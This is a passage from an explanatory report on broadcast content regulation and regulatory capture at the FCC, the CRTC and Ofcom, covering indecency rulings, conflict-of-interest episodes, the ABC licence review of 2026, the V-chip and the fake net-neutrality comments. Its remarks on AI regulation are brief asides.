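The judges were also concerned about bias. They suspected that the FCC had been more comfortable with a mainstream war film than with a documentary about blues musicians, though they found no sign that it was trying to suppress particular opinions. An official who decides whether swearing is essential to a work can easily favour a familiar culture without meaning to.

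The court listed programmes that stations had dropped or altered:

- Several CBS stations declined to repeat an award-winning documentary about the September 11 attacks, which contained firefighters' swearing and had already aired twice without complaint.
- Television stations in Phoenix cut short their live coverage of a memorial service for Pat Tillman, a football player killed in Afghanistan, because of his grieving relatives' language.
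- A Vermont station refused to show a political debate because one of the politicians had sworn on air before.
- Fox did not repeat an episode of the comedy *That '70s Show* about masturbation, although it neither showed the act nor described it in detail. The episode later won an award for its treatment of sexual health.

These examples show that stations censored themselves, but they don't all show that vagueness was the cause. A manager who cancels live coverage because someone might use the f-word may understand the rule well. A clear ban on single expletives would have caused as much self-censorship, and possibly more. The comedy is better evidence, because nobody swore in it and Fox still could not be confident of the result. Most of these accounts also came from broadcasters and their allies, who wanted the policy struck down, though a decision to drop a scheduled programme is easier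 to check than a general claim of fear.

The court thought the old list of seven words had at least been clear. It suggested that its clarity might explain the lack of indecency cases while the list was in force, but admitted that stations may simply have been politer then.

### What the Supreme Court decided in 2012

The FCC appealed, and in *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012) all eight Supreme Court justices who took part ruled against it. They decided the case on the narrow ground of fair notice, the principle that people must be able to find out what the law forbids before the government punishes them. When Cher and Richie swore and *NYPD Blue* showed the shower scene, brevity counted in a station's favour under the FCC's published guidance. The Court therefore set aside the orders about these broadcasts.

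The FCC argued that Fox had no grounds for complaint because it had not been fined. The justices disagreed, because the FCC could lawfully use its finding against Fox to increase a later fine, and a promise not to do so was not enough protection. A widely publicised rebuke from the FCC could also damage Fox's reputation with viewers and advertisers.

In ABC's case, the government relied on a 1960 statement that televised nudity "might well raise a serious question". That was weak support for a fine of more than a million dollars, especially since FCC staff had once described thirty seconds of nude buttocks as very brief and taken no action.

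The Court vacated the Second Circuit's judgment without deciding whether the indecency policy violated the First Amendment, or whether the policy in force since 2004 was too vague to apply to later broadcasts. It did not overrule *Pacifica*, although Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the decision had been wrong from the start. The FCC remained free to change its policy, and other courts could review the result.

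Under the Second Circuit's reasoning, the FCC could not fine anyone until it had written a clearer standard, but the Supreme Court's ruling lets it try to fine a station for a single expletive today, because every station has known since 2004 that it might. The station could then raise the free-speech question that the justices avoided. The Second Circuit's opinion is more useful to anyone drafting a new rule, because that court explained what was wrong with the FCC's test, while the Supreme Court addressed only when a regulator may begin to apply one.

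### A million complaints closed

In April 2013 the FCC announced that it had cut its backlog of undecided complaints by 70 per cent, or more than a million complaints (FCC, 2013), which implies that the backlog in 2012 was around a million and a half. Most of the closed complaints were too old to pursue, lacked information, fell outside the FCC's powers or failed under settled precedent, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Working on Broadcast Indecency Complaints*. Closing them ended a long period of uncertainty for stations. But the complaints that had expired produced no ruling, so neither viewers nor stations learned whether the programmes had broken the law.

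In autumn 2012 the FCC's chairman, Julius Genachowski, told staff to pursue only "egregious" cases, as Next TV's *FCC Seeks Comment on 'Egregious Complaint' Indecency Enforcement Regime* reported. In 2013 the agency asked the public whether to make this its formal policy and whether to go back to excusing isolated expletives, but it never adopted a new policy. Stations therefore faced lenient enforcement of a rule that was still strict, and a later chairman could enforce it fully without writing a new one.

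Indecency penalties have been rare since then. In 2013 Liberman Broadcasting, a Spanish-language company, agreed to pay $110,000 to settle complaints about a talk show. In 2015 the FCC proposed fining WDBJ, a television station in Roanoke, Virginia, the maximum $325,000. During an early evening news report about a former pornographic actress who had joined a volunteer rescue squad, a small sexual image from a website had appeared at the edge of the screen for about three seconds. The station said its staff had not noticed the image. Producers can't easily tell what counts as egregious if the term covers an accidental three-second image in a news report.

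### Fines that depend on a lawsuit

In June 2026 the Supreme Court clarified what an FCC fine is. The FCC had ordered the telephone companies AT&T and Verizon to pay more than $100 million for mishandling customers' location data. The companies argued that the Constitution entitled them to a jury before the agency punished them. One appeals court agreed, reasoning that the FCC would already have "adjudged guilt" by the time a jury heard the case (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T*). Two other appeals courts sided with the agency.

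In *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold the FCC's procedure for fining companies. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026) explains that a company cannot be forced to pay a fine unless the Justice Department sues to collect it, in which case the company can have a jury trial.

A broadcaster can therefore refuse to pay and wait. Many will still settle, because they need the FCC's approval to renew or sell a licence. The Communications Act forbids the FCC to use a proposed fine against a company in another proceeding unless the company has paid it or a court has ordered payment, but the FCC says it may still consider the conduct that led to the fine. Most AI developers need no licence, so they would have much less reason to pay a regulator with these powers.

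### Closing CHOI-FM

In July 2004 the CRTC went much further than a fine and refused to renew the licence of CHOI-FM, a popular rock and talk station in Quebec City. One host had suggested that a psychiatric patient did not deserve to live. Another had described African students at a local university as the children of cannibals. The station had also broadcast insults about a television weather presenter's body and sex life, and she later won damages in court.

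The CRTC had warned the station before the refusal. In 2002, after dozens of complaints, it renewed the licence for only two years and required the station to follow a code of ethics. When more complaints arrived, it held a hearing and considered another short licence or a suspension. It rejected both because it did not believe that the owner, Genex Communications, accepted its obligations or would change.

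Tens of thousands of people marched in support of the station. Many objected that the CRTC was silencing a whole service, including its music, because of what a few people had said. That was a reasonable complaint about the penalty. The CRTC could not fine broadcasters in 2004, so once short licences had failed, it had few penalties left that would hurt the owner more than the audience. Parliament gave it the power to fine broadcasters in 2023.

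The Federal Court of Appeal let CHOI-FM stay on air while it considered the case, then dismissed the appeal by the station's owner, Genex, in September 2005. Canada's Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in 2007. By then Genex had sold the station to another company, which obtained its own licence, and listeners never lost the station. A regulator that wants to punish an owner without closing a service could plan for such a sale from the start.

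### Two British cases about proportion

British courts ask whether a restriction on speech is proportionate, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than that aim justifies. But they differ in how closely they examine a broadcaster's or regulator's judgement.

For the 2001 general election, the ProLife Alliance, a party opposed to abortion, ran enough candidates in Wales to qualify for one television broadcast there. Its film included prolonged shots of mangled foetuses. The BBC and the commercial channels refused to show them because their rules banned material that offended against good taste and decency. The party then broadcast the film's soundtrack with a blank screen and the word "censored" in place of the pictures.

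The Court of Appeal ruled for the party, stressing how important political speech is during an election. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, reversed that decision by four votes to one. The party had not challenged the rule on taste and decency, only how the broadcasters had applied it. Most of the judges thought the broadcasters had applied it properly and that the Court of Appeal had in effect rewritten a rule Parliament had chosen. Lord Scott dissented because he thought voters in a democracy could cope with the pictures.

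His argument is powerful. The pictures were accurate, and they were the party's whole case. The party could still make its argument in words, but a voter who heard only the soundtrack missed what it most wanted to communicate. A warning and a late slot would have met most of the concern about children and about viewers who came across the broadcast without choosing it, while letting other voters see the film.

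In November 2008 Jon Gaunt, a radio presenter on TalkSPORT, interviewed a London councillor about a plan to stop smokers from fostering children. Gaunt had spent time in care himself and felt strongly about the plan. He called the councillor a "Nazi" and an "ignorant pig", and kept shouting over him. The station dismissed him. The next year Ofcom found that the interview had breached its rules on offence but imposed no penalty, and Gaunt asked the courts to overturn the finding.

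Gaunt lost in the High Court in 2010 and the Court of Appeal in 2011. The judges accepted that the subject was political and that Gaunt was entitled to be rude to a politician. They decided for themselves whether Ofcom's finding was proportionate, while giving weight to the regulator's experience, and they listened to the whole interview. Calling the councillor a Nazi had some connection to the argument over smoking bans, but much of the later abuse had none. The finding did not stop Gaunt from attacking the policy or interviewing aggressively, and it was easier for Ofcom to defend because there was no fine.

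### Why some decisions survived

| Decision | Notice before the broadcast or penalty | Penalty or restriction | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlin's monologue | Little | Ruling kept on file | Upheld, 5–4 |
| Cher and Richie | Guidance favoured the station | Finding only | Set aside |
| *NYPD Blue* | Guidance favoured the station | About $1.24 million | Set aside |
| Super Bowl | Earlier rulings favoured the station | $550,000 | Set aside |
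| CHOI-FM | Short licence and code of ethics | Loss of licence | Upheld |
| ProLife Alliance | Published rule | Pictures withheld | Upheld |
| Jon Gaunt | Published code | Finding only | Upheld |

Whether broadcasters had fair warning explains these results better than the severity of the penalty does. Courts upheld the harshest penalty because CHOI-FM had already been on probation for two years, but overturned a finding against Fox that carried no penalty. The ruling on Carlin's monologue is an exception, because the FCC had little earlier practice to point to and the Supreme Court still upheld it, without deciding whether the definition of indecency was too vague. Seven cases under three legal systems can't prove much, and an American court would probably have been less willing than a Canadian one to let a regulator close a radio station over its opinions.

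The absence of a fine helped Ofcom against Gaunt because the judges asked whether the interference with his speech was excessive, and a milder penalty interferes less. It didn't help the FCC against Fox because the judges in that case asked whether the network could have known the rule before the broadcasts, which doesn't depend on the penalty.

Published reasons need to connect the rule to the facts. Ofcom could do this by pointing to particular insults and to the tone of the whole interview, but the FCC's indecency rulings often made no such connection. The reasons must also rest on a rule the regulator actually has, which is why the CRTC lost over the book title and Ofcom lost to GB News.

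Treating like cases alike depends partly on searching earlier rulings. Before it fined ABC for seven seconds of nudity, the FCC could have looked up its rulings on brief nudity, found the one about thirty seconds, and either explained the difference or dropped the fine. A regulator that publishes its dismissals as well as its penalties lets stations do the same search. If the regulator cannot explain why a new case is worse, it should announce a change of policy and apply it only to later broadcasts, as the FCC did in the Bono case. The same approach would suit AI, because a company could not have trained last year's chatbot to follow a rule adopted this year.

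## Guarding against capture

Clear rules and published reasons do little good if a regulator picks its targets to please somebody. A regulator is captured when its decisions favour an industry, a government or an organised group over the public it serves. An industry can offer officials jobs and hospitality, and a government can choose who runs the regulator or threaten the people who do. Even without pressure, officials may come to favour the companies they regulate, because they share training, friends and assumptions with the people who work there.

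The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. People have since used the word "capture" for almost any decision that a company likes. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the Harvard professors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter standard. Under their test, anyone who alleges capture must define the public interest in a way that others can dispute, and show that policy shifted away from it and towards the interest of the supposed captor. They must also show that the supposed captor intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

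Evidence of cause is usually the hardest to find. If a regulator lets telephone companies raise their prices after heavy lobbying, the companies may have corrupted it, or they may have been right about their costs. Carpenter and Moss wrote about industries, but the test also applies to a president.

It works less well for a shared outlook, which can develop without anyone intending it. James Kwak, a law professor who wrote a chapter of the same book, thought that officials tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. The commissioners who found swearing more acceptable from soldiers than from blues musicians may be an example.

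One way to look for a shared outlook is to count whom officials meet. In 2003 the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative non-profit, found that while preparing to relax the limits on media ownership, FCC officials had met privately with the biggest broadcasters 71 times and with the two main consumer groups five times. It also found that FCC staff had taken about 2,500 trips in eight years, mostly at the industry's expense. The trips appear to have been legal, but Democracy Now! pointed out that no consumer watchdog had paid for any of them. An official who promised nothing on such a trip could still come home knowing the industry's arguments much better than anyone else's.

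### Jobs before and after the FCC

People often move between the FCC and the companies it regulates, a pattern known as the revolving door. In January 2011 Commissioner Meredith Attwell Baker voted to let the cable company Comcast take over NBCUniversal. Four months later she announced she was leaving to lobby for the merged company. She said nobody there had approached her about a job until well after the vote. The commission approved the deal by four votes to one, so it would have passed without her. Even if one doubts her account, the case does not show that the prospect of a job changed the commission's decision.

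William Gormley examined split votes at the FCC in the mid-1970s and found that commissioners who had worked in broadcasting sided with the industry somewhat more often, though party predicted their votes better. Jeffrey Cohen studied votes from 1955 to 1974 and also found a modest effect of past employment. He found some sign that commissioners who later took industry jobs became friendlier to the industry in their last year, which is suspicious because people tend to look for their next job towards the end of the current one. An AI evaluator who hopes to work for the company whose model they are testing has a similar reason to be lenient.

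The careers of recent FCC chairmen offer mixed evidence on whether industry ties influence regulators. Tom Wheeler had led the trade associations for cable and for mobile phones, yet in 2015 he pushed through strict rules on internet providers that both industries opposed. Ajit Pai, a former Verizon lawyer, repealed those rules in 2017 and now runs the mobile phone association. But his party had opposed the rules from the start, so his vote doesn't show that his old employer or a future one influenced him.

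Banning people with industry experience would deprive a regulator of much of its expertise. Making officials wait before taking industry jobs would preserve more of that expertise, and it addresses the period when Cohen found the shift.

### A beer with Bell

Small Canadian internet providers rent lines from large companies such as Bell, at wholesale rates that the CRTC sets. In August 2019 the commission cut those rates, some by more than 40 per cent. Bell asked it to reconsider in December. About a week later the CRTC's chairman, Ian Scott, met alone in an Ottawa pub with Mirko Bibic, Bell's chief operating officer, who was about to become its chief executive. In May 2021 the CRTC abandoned most of the cuts.

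When the Toronto Star reported the meeting later that year, Scott said that he had been having a beer with someone he had known for years and had broken no rules. Bell had recorded the meeting in Canada's public lobbying register. TekSavvy, one of the small providers, asked the federal cabinet to restore the rate cuts and remove Scott. The cabinet did not change the rates, and Scott served out his term.

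The decision clearly moved towards Bell's interest. It is harder to say whether it moved away from the public's, because Canadian law directs the CRTC to consider both affordable prices and investment in networks, and the commission said it had found errors in its 2019 calculations. The evidence that the beer led to the decision is weak. The decision came seventeen months later, other commissioners took part, and the cabinet had warned in August 2020 that the lower rates might discourage investment in some cases. Bell had also made its argument openly, in writing.

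So the episode doesn't prove capture, but Scott should not have met Bibic at the pub. TekSavvy could answer Bell's written application but not anything Bibic might have said there. A regulator deciding a dispute between companies is doing much the same job as a judge, and a judge who met one side alone while its case was open would have to explain why he should stay on it.

### Tickets from Paramount

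CBS televises the Kennedy Center Honors, an annual gala in Washington for performing artists. For years the network or its parent company, now Paramount, has given tickets to FCC commissioners. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2026 that seven of the ten commissioners who had served since 2016 had accepted tickets, worth more than $260,000 in total. ProPublica later put FCC chairman Brendan Carr's share at over $75,000, from eight galas.

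In December 2025 Carr and his wife watched a gala from a private box with Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison. Similar seats sold for $125,000 each, but Carr disclosed a pair of tickets worth $12,390. Commissioner Olivia Trusty also attended as Paramount's guest. Five months earlier, she and Carr had cast the two votes that approved Paramount's $8 billion merger with Skydance Media. Hours after the gala, Paramount launched a hostile bid for Warner Bros. Discovery, which also needs the FCC's approval.

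Neither commissioner answered ProPublica's questions. An FCC spokesperson said that the agency's ethics officers had cleared such visits for years, under presidents of both parties, and Paramount said that CBS had invited officials from both parties for decades. Federal rules ban gifts from companies an agency regulates. They make an exception for widely attended gatherings that further the agency's work, but in 2007 the government's ethics office advised that performing arts events don't qualify. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked the FCC's inspector general to investigate both the gifts and whoever authorised them (*IG must investigate Paramount gifts to FCC officials*).

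The gifts are a clear conflict of interest, but the commissioners' later behaviour makes it hard to argue that the gifts influenced them. Four commissioners took tickets in December 2024, while the Skydance merger was before them. The next month one of them, departing chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel, dismissed a complaint that CBS had shown bias in editing an interview with Kamala Harris. Carr, who had also taken tickets, reopened it within days. Anna Gomez, another of the four, voted against the merger in July.

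Paramount also made large concessions to get the merger through. CBS paid President Trump $16 million to settle his lawsuit over the Harris interview, and the FCC took up the merger two days after he posted that the money had arrived. Paramount then promised to end its diversity programmes and appoint someone to review complaints of bias. This looks more like a government using a regulator to get what it wanted from a company than a company capturing its regulator. ABC, too, had paid for commissioners to attend dinners, and that did not protect it.

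The commissioners should still refuse the tickets. Even if the FCC approves the Warner takeover on its merits, many people will reasonably suspect otherwise, and a court may too. Paramount has agreed to wait until June 2027 at the latest while several states challenge the deal.

### A council that its members pay for

The Canadian Broadcast Standards Council looks captured by design, because private stations fund it, help fill its panels and wrote its codes through their own association.

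It nevertheless rules against its members, and its rulings sometimes hurt them. In 1997 it found that stations in Montreal and Toronto had broken its codes by carrying Howard Stern's show, which was drawing large audiences and had abused French Canadians. The Montreal station dropped him the following year, while the Toronto station kept him until 2001. It also ruled against the member in its first decision on "Money for Nothing".

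Counting such rulings would not settle the question, because the staff could be lenient with stations even if the panel is strict, and the staff's rejection letters stay private. A ruling against one station can also serve the industry as a whole, because a council that never found fault would give the CRTC a reason to take over. To check for bias, an independent reviewer could judge a random sample of the rejected complaints without knowing what the staff had decided.

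If the industry has skewed the system in its favor, the penalties are probably where it has done so. Even a completely impartial panel could do no more than make a station read out an announcement. The CRTC, the public regulator, endorsed this arrangement and approved the *Equitable Portrayal Code*, so it shares responsibility for how mild the penalties are.

### Licences and appointments

Governments have put pressure on broadcasting regulators for as long as licences have existed. In 1969, after President Nixon gave a speech on Vietnam, his new FCC chairman telephoned the television networks to ask for transcripts of their commentators' remarks about it. Nixon's tapes record him predicting in September 1972 that the Washington Post would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licences. Within months, groups that included his friends and supporters had challenged the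 licences of the Post's two Florida stations. The challenges failed, but they cost the company over a million dollars in legal fees while the newspaper was reporting on Watergate.

The British government tried a quieter method in 2021. Ministers wanted Paul Dacre, a former editor of the Daily Mail and a fierce critic of the BBC, to chair Ofcom, but an interview panel judged him not appointable. Ministers could have appointed him anyway, but they would have had to consult the public appointments commissioner and justify the choice publicly. Instead they reran the competition with a revised job description. Dacre withdrew in November 2021, blaming the civil service. The next spring, ministers appointed Michael Grade, a Conservative peer who had run Channel 4 and ITV and chaired the BBC.

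This was at most an attempt at capture, since Dacre never took office and no policy changed. A government may also legitimately want a chairman who agrees with its aims. But the rerun looks bad, because a panel's verdict means little if ministers can repeat the process until they get a different one. As a result, Ofcom had only an interim chair for more than a year while Parliament was preparing to give it power over social media.

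### Eight ABC licences

ABC, a Disney subsidiary, owns eight television stations, including those in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. On 28 April 2026 the FCC ordered all eight to apply within thirty days to renew their licences. According to ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the licences had between two and a half and just over five years left. Until that week the FCC had not called in a licence early for more than half a century, and it had never done so for all of a network's own stations at once.

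An FCC rule allows early renewal when the agency considers it "essential to the proper conduct of a hearing or investigation". The investigation in this case concerned employment. The FCC suspected that Disney had used race and sex in decisions on hiring, promotion and pay, in the name of diversity. FCC's *Defendants’ Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that Disney's answers were so incomplete after a year of questions that the agency needed another way to get information. ABC's answer was that the FCC was punishing it for what it broadcast. The two accounts run alongside each other:

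| Date | Employment investigation | Dispute over programmes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Carr tells Disney about the investigation | |
| June 2025 | FCC sends its first questions | |
| September 2025 | | Carr threatens ABC with "additional work for the FCC" over remarks by its late-night host Jimmy Kimmel |
| February 2026 | FCC sends more questions | FCC opens its inquiry into *The View* |
| 21 April | Disney replies | |
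| 27 April | | President Trump objects to a Kimmel joke |
| 28 April | FCC calls in the licences | |
| 15 May | Staff send Disney eleven pages on what its reply lacked | The Financial Times quotes Carr: "If you didn't take us seriously, now you should" |
| 16 July | | ABC doesn't televise a presidential address live, and Trump calls during it for the network to lose its licences |

The FCC has a real defense, set out in the left-hand column. The investigation began months before Carr's threat over Kimmel, and Disney had asked for more time and narrower questions. Intentional discrimination can be a lawful reason to refuse a renewal. But the FCC can subpoena documents, which is a more obvious way to get them from a company than putting its stations at risk. Its staff also did not explain in detail what was missing until after the order, when Disney could no longer avoid the review by supplying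 it. After the July address, Carr said the review would consider ABC's decision not to carry the speech, which has nothing to do with hiring.

ABC and Disney sued on 18 August. To prove retaliation, they had to show that the FCC had acted because of speech the First Amendment protects, and that the action would deter a broadcaster of ordinary firmness from speaking. ABC argued that the review was itself a punishment, since the FCC could not lawfully grant a renewal so early and could only prolong the case or rule against the stations. As an example of the pressure, it said it had streamed the July address on its online news channel, which it would not ordinarily have done.

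The FCC replied that it would grant the renewals if the stations qualified, and that they could keep broadcasting throughout the review and any appeal. It argued that ABC had to wait for a final decision and then go to an appeals court. Carr made the same point in the headline of Hearn (2026), *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*. This argument has some force, because companies could stall any investigation if they could sue as soon as it became uncomfortable. But a station that has to wait years for a ruling may spend those years avoiding whatever annoyed the government.

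### The injunction

On 25 November 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan, of the federal district court in Washington, ordered the FCC to stop the early review while the lawsuit continues, and refused to dismiss the case. "This is not a close case," she wrote. She thought the threat of losing the licences was serious enough to deter an ordinary broadcaster from speaking freely, whether or not the FCC ever carried it out.

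AliKhan found the evidence of cause mostly in public statements by Trump and Carr. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that she counted eleven occasions in two years when the president called for ABC to lose its licences over its editorial decisions. She wrote that Carr had taken this rhetoric "as his marching orders". NPR's headline slightly overstates the ruling, because AliKhan decided only that ABC was likely to win, which is the standard for a preliminary injunction. A full trial could still turn out differently.

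Kunzelman and Bedayn report in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* that ABC also asked for an order against "any actions, formal or informal" that the FCC might take to coerce its editorial choices. The judge refused because ABC had not said what those future threats might be, apart from the licence review. The refusal seems right, since the FCC could hardly obey an order whose limits nobody had described. But it leaves the FCC with other ways to press ABC, including the dispute over *The View*.

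An FCC spokesperson called the decision against the agency "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law". Two days later Carr told CNBC that the FCC would "continue" its legal action against ABC, according to *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr Plans Continued Legal Action Against ABC Over Kimmel's Jokes* (DailyFoxNews, 2026). *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026) reported that he was still defiant on 30 November. The government has sixty days to appeal and had not announced an appeal by then.

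Of all these episodes, the ABC review comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. The public has an interest in a licensing system that ignores a station's politics, the FCC departed from fifty years of practice, and the president had demanded the result. The evidence was unusually easy to find, though, because the people involved had posted it online or said it in interviews. If Trump had made his eleven demands privately, ABC would have had little evidence beyond the suspicious timing.

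### Which safeguards held

Fixed terms are supposed to let officials make decisions that the people who appointed them dislike. FCC commissioners serve five years, but *Trump v. Slaughter* has made it much easier for a president to dismiss them. Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority in that case, and ABC points out that his separate opinion cited the FCC's threats over Kimmel as a warning about agencies with too much power. A secure term would not have helped ABC, since Carr showed no sign of wanting to resist the president. Fixed terms can also protect officials from accountability. In Canada, one helped Scott stay in office after the story about the pub.

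The rule that splits the FCC's seats between the parties did not stop the review either. Staff in the agency's Media Bureau issued the order, so Gomez, the only Democratic commissioner, could not vote against it. The FCC approved a takeover of the station owner Tegna the same way. Gomez could still object publicly. In an FCC statement, she called the review order the agency's "most egregious action" against the First Amendment so far, and ABC quoted another of her criticisms at the start of its complaint. A dissenter inside an agency is useful for what she can say publicly, even when she can't win a vote. Congress could strengthen the rule by requiring commissioners to vote and give written reasons before the FCC reviews any licence early.

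Published records were better at exposing problems than preventing them. Canada's lobbying register listed the Bell meeting, and ethics forms revealed the Paramount tickets. But the FCC released Carr's latest form more than a month after ProPublica first asked for it, and no register covers what a president says to a chairman. Publication works best when it comes early enough to affect the decision. If officials had to disclose a private meeting within a few days, the other side could respond while the case was still open.

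Under a levy, regulated companies pay the regulator's costs, as they largely do for all three of these bodies. The regulator doesn't have to compete with hospitals and schools for tax money, and because the companies can't withhold the fees, they gain little influence by paying them. But politicians still control the total. Congress decides each year how much the FCC may spend and tells it to recover the money in fees. A levy also doesn't protect against a chairman who agrees with the government, and ABC's stations were in effect helping to pay for the case against them through their fees.

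Court review worked, but slowly and at ABC's expense. It took almost seven months to stop the FCC's review of ABC's licenses, and by then the midterm elections were over, ABC had changed what it streamed, and *The View* had stopped inviting candidates. Commander (2026), in *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*, reports that Gomez called the FCC "a paper tiger" after the ruling and told other broadcasters to choose "courage over capitulation". Disney can follow that advice more easily than the owner of one small station can. Even Paramount, which could certainly afford lawyers, settled with the president while its merger awaited approval.

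Courts help even less when people think a regulator is too friendly to a broadcaster. An advocacy group wants the FCC to reconsider Fox's licence in Philadelphia. Objectors normally need a decision from the commissioners before they can challenge a staff ruling in court, so the commissioners can keep a case from judges by not voting on it. The group accused the agency of doing this, according to Law360's *FCC Evading Courts With 'Gamesmanship,' DC Circ. Told*, and the FCC asked the appeals court not to force a decision. A deadline would remove the incentive to delay. If the commissioners had not voted within, say, six months, the law could treat that as a refusal and let the objectors sue.

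## Building technical competence

A regulator that resists all pressure can still make mistakes if it doesn't understand what it regulates. For most of their history, the FCC, Ofcom and the CRTC needed little technical knowledge to judge content. When Ofcom ruled on London Live's interview with David Icke, its staff only had to watch an 80-minute recording and apply the code. Every viewer had seen the same programme, so anyone who doubted the ruling could watch it too.

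A video app predicts what each person will watch next and picks from millions of clips, so two sisters get different feeds and no single recording shows what the app does. To find out how often the app shows 14-year-old girls material that glorifies depression, a regulator needs the company's records of which clips it showed each user, or test accounts that behave like 14-year-old girls. The regulator also needs software to sort the clips, and someone who knows how far to trust that software. If the service generates content, the material doesn't exist until somebody asks for it.

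A filter's accuracy figure can mislead people who don't know what else to ask. Suppose one clip in 1,000 glorifies depression, and a filter catches 95 per cent of those clips but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a million clips, it flags 950 correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so more than nine in ten of its flags are mistakes. The company could truthfully tell a regulator that its filter catches 95 per cent of the bad material, and a regulator without a statistician might not ask how many other clips it flags.

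### The V-chip

In 1996 the US Congress required manufacturers to put a V-chip in new television sets so that parents could block programmes. From January 2000 every new set with a screen of 13 inches or more had one. According to Figliola's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011), the television signal carried a code for the programme's rating, such as TV-PG or TV-14, with letters for violence, sex, coarse language or suggestive dialogue. A parent entered a password and chose which ratings the chip would block.

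The V-chip was attractive because the government banned nothing and each family could apply its own standards. But few families used it. The Kaiser Family Foundation's *Few Parents Use V-Chip to Block TV Sex and Violence* (2001) reported that 40 per cent of parents owned a set with the chip and 17 per cent of those were using it, or 7 per cent of all parents. By the middle of the decade, the share of all parents using it had reached 15 per cent. That was 42 per cent of the parents who knew they had a chip, so only about a third of all parents can have known they had one.

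Many parents also didn't understand the labels. Figliola reports that among parents of children aged two to six, 28 per cent knew what TV-Y7 meant and 13 per cent thought it meant the opposite. Only 12 per cent knew that "FV" had to do with violence, and 8 per cent thought it stood for "family viewing".

The chip depended on accurate ratings, but the networks rate their own programmes and have a reason to be lenient, since a stricter rating can reduce their audience and advertising. In Kaiser's research, 52 per cent of parents thought most programmes were rated accurately and 39 per cent thought most were not. TV Technology's *FCC Unsure of TV Content Ratings Accuracy* cites a 2018 industry survey in which 94 per cent were satisfied with the ratings' accuracy. Both surveys measured opinion rather than accuracy, and a parent who never checks a rating may still be satisfied with it.

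The industry's own board has carried out spot checks since 2020. The Motion Picture Association, the National Association of Broadcasters and NCTA say in their *Joint Comments* (2026) that these checks have led to about two changes of rating or label a year, which they treat as a sign of consistency. They don't say how many programmes the board checked, and two errors in 50 would be much worse than two in 5,000. They also report that 40 per cent of parents now use a V-chip or the controls on their cable or satellite system, but that figure doesn't show how many use the V-chip.

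There is little independent evidence. *Tobacco and Alcohol on Television*, a study of programmes popular with teenage boys in Ohio, found that programmes with the same rating varied widely in how much smoking and drinking they contained. None of the labels covers smoking or drinking, so the finding shows how little a parent can learn from a rating about a subject the system leaves out. It doesn't show that the networks broke their own guidelines.

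The V-chip could not have blocked the Super Bowl broadcast that drew the most indecency complaints, because sports programmes carry no rating. Adding a code to the signal is easy, but someone still has to decide what deserves a label. In April the FCC (2026) asked whether children's programmes with "gender identity themes" should carry a different rating or a warning. Some parents want to know about such themes in advance, while others would object to a label that treats a transgender character as a hazard.

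### A cyberattack that didn't happen

In 2017 the FCC was planning to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. On 7 May the comedian John Oliver urged his television audience to write to the agency in support of net neutrality. The FCC's online comment system then became so slow that many people couldn't use it. The next day the FCC announced that it had suffered "multiple distributed denial-of-service attacks", meaning that someone had flooded the system with traffic from many computers. According to Next TV's *FCC Report Finds HBO's Oliver-Incented Deluge Crashed Agency's Electronic Comment System* (2018), the FCC's chief information officer, David Bray, told the chairman's office he was "99.9% confident" that outsiders were responsible.

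The FCC's inspector general, its internal investigator, rejected this account in August 2018. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Internal Report Proving the FCC Made Up a Cyberattack* quotes the findings at length. The investigators blamed a surge of real visitors and flaws in the system's design, and called the FCC's announcement "a rush to judgment" at best. Staff had not done the analysis needed to find the cause, or prepared any of the documents the agency's procedures required after an attack. FCC managers had known Oliver might cover the subject but had not warned the technical staff.

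An analyst could have checked the FCC's own server logs to see whether the traffic rose just after Oliver spoke and whether the visitors were trying to file comments. Instead, the agency told two senators that its analysis of the logs pointed to automated bots. The inspector general referred the matter to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute. In *Chairman Pai Statement On Office Of Inspector General Report*, Pai blamed Bray for giving him inaccurate information. Fortune (2018) pointed out that the agency had had ample time to check. A friend of Bray's told Gizmodo that the investigators never contacted him.

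The FCC later gave the system more capacity. Auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, examined the security of three FCC systems and made 136 recommendations. GAO's *Information Security* (2020) reports that the FCC had carried out 85 of them by November 2019 and had not started on 41.

### Eighteen million fake comments

The same proceeding drew more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, gives the main sources:

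| Source | Fake comments | Position on net neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | More than 8.5 million | Against |
| A 19-year-old in California | More than 7.7 million | For |
| Unidentified | More than 1.6 million | For |

Only about four million of the 22 million comments the FCC received on repealing net neutrality were genuine. Slightly more of the fake comments supported net neutrality than opposed it, but the industry's campaign for repeal was more organised. Broadband for America, whose members included AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on the campaign, or about 50 cents a comment. According to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*, the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

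They hired marketing firms to recruit supporters through offers such as discounted children's films and free trials of "male enhancement products". Nearly all of these firms instead invented the responses, using names and addresses they already had. One took its names from a data breach, and one comment used the name of a man who had died seven years earlier. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that two of the firms, LCX and Lead ID, each made up responses for 1.5 million people. Six firms agreed to pay a total of about $5 million. James did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, though her office said the organisers had ignored warning signs.

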